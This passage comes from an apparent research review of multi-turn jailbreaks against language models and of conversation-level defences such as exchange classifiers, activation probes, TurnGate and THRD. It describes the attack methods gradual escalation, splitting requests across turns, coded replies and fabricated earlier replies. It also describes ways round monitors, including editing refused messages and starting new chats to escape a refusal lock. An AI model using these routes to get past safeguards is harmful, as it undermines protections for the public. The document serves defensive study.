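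Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged untouched text as altered. It detected about 35% of the insertions into its reasoning but only about 9% of the invented earlier replies, which are the closest match to a fabricated history. In another 28% of the invented-reply cases, it went back to its own preference without identifying the reply as foreign. In the remaining 63% or so, it neither detected the reply nor departed from it.

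Across eight models, the ability to detect inserted text had almost no correlation with the tendency to resist it. Rephrasing the text in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Resistance depended much more on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. A model that goes back to its usual answer may therefore just have a strong preference, without having noticed any tampering.

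Detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning, but warning models about possible prefills also led to more false alarms. In a separate test, 14 models read conversations in which another source had replaced one of the assistant's replies. Several identified the replacement well above chance when asked. When simply told to continue, they almost never mentioned it, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

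Some apparent recognition also came from unintended clues in the test. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and its answers changed when Wang and colleagues removed the tags. Some models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded.

These results qualify the third explanation. Some models have information that could reveal an invented reply, but they seldom use it unless asked, and they often continue as if the reply were genuine. Training a model to make the comparison routinely might help against invented replies. It would help much less against a user who rewrites only their own messages, because there would be no invented reply to detect.

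Heavy use of the regenerate button might still leave a trace. Suppose the staff member in the library example generates a hundred notices and keeps the only loose one. The bot wrote that notice, but it may have given the wording a low probability. G. and Lindsey showed that a single unlikely word, drawn from the model's own range of options, can make the model less certain about the next word. They did not test whether this effect could distinguish a model's first reply from one that someone picked out of many attempts.

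## How current models and whole-conversation safeguards hold up

Defences that look strong can fail when someone tests them with a conversation. For the 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three testers could try each request, each for at most 30 minutes. They could choose between three levels of randomness, but could not rewrite the model's replies or use a prefill. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both agreed that it had worked.

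The researchers compared the testers with six automated attacks that used a single prompt.

| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one of the six succeeded | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

Cygnet is a closed system, and its automated test results come from its developers' own paper. It looked safer than circuit breakers in those tests, but people broke it more often, so the automated tests ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

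The comparison changes two things at once, because the testers were human and could hold a conversation. Holding a conversation probably explains much of the gap. In the Microsoft tests described earlier, automated Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, close to the 51.7% that people achieved. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the match may be partly coincidence.

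### Recent models under attack

Researchers have since tested much newer models, mostly with automated attackers, but under very different conditions.

| Test | Success rate | What the attacker could do | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 75.4% | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Approval by a human reviewer and GPT-4o |
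| Zhang and colleagues, X-Teaming on GPT-5 | 25.2% | Ten interactions, up to three retries per turn | Agreement of three automated judges |
| Wei and colleagues, X-Teaming on GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.9% | Five turns, then up to five more from an earlier point with a shortened history | Top score from one judge |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | One invented dialogue per request, reused from attacks on other models | A complete or nearly complete answer |

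The table doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Luna is easier to jailbreak than GPT-5, because Luna's attacker could go back and drop early turns, and had to satisfy one judge instead of three. With five turns and no second phase, the same attack on Luna succeeded only 13.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7's low rate is also hard to interpret, because the attacker never adapted the dialogues to that model.

Some differences are also too small to mean anything. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent 40 dialogues to each closed model, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 15% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 17.5% is one dialogue.

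In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and found no broad protocol that organisations applied consistently to the leading models. Threat models, attempt budgets, judges and reporting all differed. They avoided comparing numbers across papers when these differences changed what the numbers measured, and they recommend that researchers fix attempt budgets in advance.

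Comparisons within one study are safer. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested six open models, first with a single-prompt attack. The attack succeeded at most 11% of the time against Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1, with or without an added defence. Granite 4.1 and Phi-4 were much more vulnerable. For this attack, choosing a more resistant model helped more than adding a defence to a vulnerable one.

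The researchers then split each request into four parts and sent them over several turns while a monitor followed the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 went from no successful attacks in 100 with single prompts to a jailbreak rate of 75.7%, while OLMo 3.1 went from none to 5%. The single-prompt test had not revealed this difference between the models.

These figures all come from academic tests, none of which covered Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They show that multi-turn attacks still worked on several models in 2026, but they aren't enough to rank the companies' best systems.

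### Judging a message or a conversation

Many safeguards score each message separately. Suppose the library adds a filter that blocks requests for slang. The filter would allow a request to make the notice "a touch more relaxed" because it doesn't ask for slang. A safeguard that checks the whole conversation could detect that each notice is less formal than the one before.

The first kind of filter computes a score $f(q_t)$ from the latest message. The second computes $f(h_t, r_t)$ from the history up to that message and the model's proposed reply. The reply matters because the same question can lead to a general explanation or to usable instructions, and a filter that runs before the model answers can't distinguish between the two.

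In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single prompts, by applying them separately at each turn. Both stopped every attempt by AutoDAN, a single-prompt attack. However, the multi-turn attack X-Teaming still succeeded on HarmBench requests 47.4% to 63.5% of the time against PROACT and 17.5% to 86.2% of the time against SAGE, depending on the model. Tempest, another multi-turn attack, succeeded less than 7% of the time on the same requests against either defence. Scoring turns separately can therefore stop some multi-turn attacks, but success against one is weak evidence that a defence will stop another.

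General-purpose guard models also let many multi-turn attacks through. *D-Judge* (2026) compared defences against five such attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming. The best guard model, QwenGuard, lowered the average attack success rate from 58.3% to 40.4%.

### Anthropic's exchange classifiers

Anthropic's earlier "constitutional classifiers" used one filter for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The company trained them on artificial examples based on a written list of rules about dangerous weapons. Attackers got round both filters by scattering a request through harmless material so that the prompt looked innocent, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

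*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it and takes the preceding text into account. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, the researchers screened all traffic with a simple filter and sent only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the filter is a probe that reads the chatbot's own activations. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

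| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Number found | Computing cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 0.0187 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 0.0088 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 0.0051 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Costs are given relative to the older system. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

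Anthropic found that the system would refuse 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those queries would really be dangerous, so the false-alarm rate must be lower.

The evidence that the final system is more robust than the others is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They made about 198,000 attempts on it. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in other ways, including which model was being protected. Experts outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the two-stage version that worked across all the questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

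Training the probe involved a problem that also arises in gradual escalation. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin exactly like a harmless one. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of innocent openings. The researchers therefore gave each position $k$ in the text a weight that depends on the probe's own suspicion there:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

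Here $z_k$ is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word has little effect. With scores of −2, 0 and 2 at three positions, the weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%. The probe therefore learns mostly from the part where the harm is clearest, and it can give the innocent opening a low score.

This method should suit conversations that turn harmful late, but the main results don't include a separate success rate for gradual escalation. The system also covers only a narrow set of dangerous subjects, so its results don't show how well an exchange classifier would protect against others, such as harassment or fraud.

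### TurnGate and the right moment to block

A safeguard for gradual escalation has to decide when to step in as well as whether to. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as the first turn at which the conversation would give the user enough information to do harm:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(h_t, r_t, g) = 1\}$$

where $g$ is the harmful goal and $\text{Suff}$ is 1 if the history and the proposed reply together contain enough to achieve it. A block before $t^*$ interrupts a conversation that is still safe. A block after it is too late, because the user already has the information. In harmless conversations there is no such turn, so the safeguard should never block.

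TurnGate, their filter, holds back each reply until it has made this decision. The researchers built it from a small open model, Qwen3 4B, and a dataset of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. They rewarded the filter for blocking at the right turn and penalised it for missing an attack, blocking too soon or interrupting a harmless conversation. During training and testing, they gave it only the conversation, not the user's goal.

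| Monitor | Attacks missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 4B without this training | 70.8% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, whole conversation | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
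| Qwen3 4B, trained with one label per conversation | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 39.1% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the attacks, but half of those blocks came before the conversation had become dangerous. The filter in the last row missed even fewer attacks, but it blocked far more harmless conversations. Training on labels for individual turns evidently made TurnGate less quick to block, but its timing was still unreliable.

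The false-alarm rate of 16.6% would be too high for ordinary use, but these conversations were unusually hard to classify because the researchers chose harmless questions that share the vocabulary of the harmful ones. In one example, a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking over three turns. TurnGate allowed the whole conversation, while three other monitors each blocked it at a different turn.

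TurnGate missed more attacks on subjects it wasn't trained on. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity. When trained on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% when trained on chemistry. A company would probably need training conversations for every kind of harm it wanted to prevent.

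The researchers also tested TurnGate against a live attacker that could return to an earlier turn after a block and try a different route. The attacker succeeded on 26% of requests in one round of five attempts, and on just under 68% with five rounds. TurnGate still did better than the other defences they tested, including one that let through about 77%, but it was much less effective when the attacker could keep trying. If every request had been equally difficult and each round independent, the attacker would have succeeded on about 78% after five rounds, so some requests were probably much harder than others.

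### THRD, which needs no new training

Ma and colleagues take a different approach in THRD, which adds up signs of risk over a conversation by prompting existing models. One component scores the current message from 1 to 5. Another reads the history and judges whether it is leading somewhere harmful. A third checks whether the model's replies might help someone do harm. The system then combines their judgments:

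$$F_t = R_t + \left(1 - \frac{R_t - 1}{4}\right)\Omega_{t-1}$$

$R_t$ is the score for the current message, and $\Omega_{t-1}$ combines the warnings about the history and the replies from the previous turn. The system answers normally if the result is 2.0 or less, answers with extra safety instructions if it is between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. It also adds a penalty when the risk keeps rising.

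Suppose a message scores 2. With no earlier warnings, the result is 2, and the system answers normally. If earlier warnings make $\Omega_{t-1}$ equal to 2.4, the result is $2 + 0.75 \times 2.4 = 3.8$, and the system refuses the same message. The system refuses a message that scores 5 whatever came before it.

On the HarmBench requests, THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama 3 8B. Removing the component that reads the history raised the Llama figure to 26.1%, and removing the one that scores the current message raised it to 25.4%, so both kinds of information mattered. The order of the earlier turns mattered less. Shuffling them before analysis raised the Tempest attack's success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama.

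These rates are much lower than TurnGate's miss rate, but THRD may have a serious drawback. Once it refuses a message, it refuses everything else in the conversation, so a mistaken refusal ends a harmless conversation. This lock does stop some attackers from recovering, since X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2% without it.

The researchers measured false alarms only on single prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Refusals of these prompts rose by 2.8 percentage points, to 12.4% on Qwen and 18.8% on Llama. False alarms accumulate over a conversation, just as an attacker's successes do over repeated attempts. If a system wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages and the errors were independent, it would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns. The errors probably aren't independent, because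 a conversation on a sensitive subject will keep producing similar messages.

THRD also seems to intervene very early. It had refused about 74% of the X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 91% of those on Llama by the second turn. That is good for security, but many harmless conversations might look equally suspicious by then. Testing THRD on harmless conversations like those in TurnGate's dataset would show whether it can distinguish them from attacks.

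Speed is another obstacle. The full analysis took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 seconds on Llama, mostly because of the component that reads the history. The system doesn't run every component on every turn, but delays of this length would be very noticeable in a chat.

### Whether a separate monitor is harder to mislead

There is good reason to expect that a monitor could resist steering better than the chatbot does, because it only has to classify the conversation, not continue it. A series of compliant replies makes another compliant reply more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the monitor more likely to label the conversation "harmless". Ma and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models recognised harmful content better when judging a text than when writing one.

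However, the monitor usually runs on a language model too, and it reads much of the same text as the chatbot. Innocent turns are also evidence that a conversation is innocent, so a monitor that considers the history should lower its estimate of the risk after ten reasonable questions about chemistry. An attacker can exploit that lower estimate even when the monitor is working as intended.

In the TurnGate tests, GPT-5.2 missed 41.2% of attacks when it monitored only the user's messages and 78.7% when it also read the chatbot's replies, which suggests that more context doesn't always help. The chatbot's careful, helpful answers may have made the conversations look legitimate. But the two monitors also had different instructions. The first had to judge whether the messages together led to a harmful goal, while the second had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. The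 second also blocked only half as many harmless conversations, so it may have been less likely to block any conversation. With Qwen3 4B, the monitor that read the whole conversation missed fewer attacks than the one that read only the user's messages.

The evidence on monitors that read activations is more direct. In Microsoft's tests with Crescendo, probes classified less of the same harmful reply as harmful when they were given more of the conversation before it. Anthropic's probe could have a similar weakness, since it reads the activations of a model taking part in the conversation. But Anthropic trained its probe differently and on other data, so Microsoft's result may not apply.

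If the probe failed in this way, the stronger classifier might not help, because it receives only the exchanges that the probe flags. In other cases the design has an advantage, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the outside classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that combining them worked better than combining two outside classifiers. Sending a random sample of the unflagged exchanges to the stronger classifier would show how often the probe misses something that the classifier would catch.

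A monitor must also be capable enough to understand the attack. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that using a separate model as a judge was promising against multi-turn attacks, but only if the judge was sufficiently capable. The paper warned that there might be no equally capable monitor for more advanced future systems.

In the TurnGate tests, suitable training seems to have mattered more than size. A small model with that training missed far fewer attacks than the much more capable GPT-5.2 without it. All the monitors tested were separate from the chatbot, yet most missed more than half of the attacks. A separate monitor has a different task from the chatbot, but it still has to learn how harmless questions can combine into a harmful conversation.

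No study described here isolates the effect of conversation history on a separate monitor. Researchers could measure it by adapting the experiment proposed earlier for chatbots. If the monitor flagged the final exchange as harmful when shown it alone and after an unrelated conversation, but not after the conversation that led up to it, that history would have caused the failure.

### What a monitor sees after an edit

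Removing a refusal from the chatbot's input also hides it from any monitor that reads the same input, so the fifth attempt at a request looks like the first.

TurnGate bases each decision on the messages and replies delivered so far, the current message and the proposed reply, but not on branches the user has abandoned. THRD analyses the conversation history, and Anthropic's exchange classifier reads a reply together with the text before it. The descriptions of THRD and the classifier don't mention adding abandoned branches either.

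This matters particularly for THRD, because its lock takes effect after the first refusal. If a service stored the lock with the abandoned branch, the user could escape it by editing the refused message. If the service attached the lock to the whole chat, editing would not help, but the user could still start a new chat. Ma and colleagues did not test edits, so it isn't clear how much protection would remain.

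No published test seems to have compared a monitor given only the current branch with one also given the abandoned branches. The live attacks on TurnGate come close, since the attacker could backtrack after a block, but the researchers did not vary the filter's input. Their data could have supported the comparison, because they produced the training conversations with a search that explored many branches, but they kept only the path that led to each success.

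The closest evidence comes from monitoring across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that their monitor, which compares similar requests from different accounts, also caught ordinary jailbreaks because attackers reused variants of the same attempt. Edited messages are often close variants of one another, so a similar system might detect repeated rewriting within a chat. However, the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the tests did not include edited conversations.

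The value of the abandoned branches would depend on how often innocent users rewrite refused messages. Suppose one conversation in 100 is an attack (odds of 1:99), and the monitor detects four refused attempts at the same request. If each such attempt is three times as common in attacks as in innocent conversations, the odds rise to 81:99 and the probability of an attack to 45%. If it is only 1.2 times as common, the probability rises to about 2%. To find out which figure is closer to reality, researchers would need edit histories from ordinary users as well as attackers, including people correcting a typo or explaining what they had meant.
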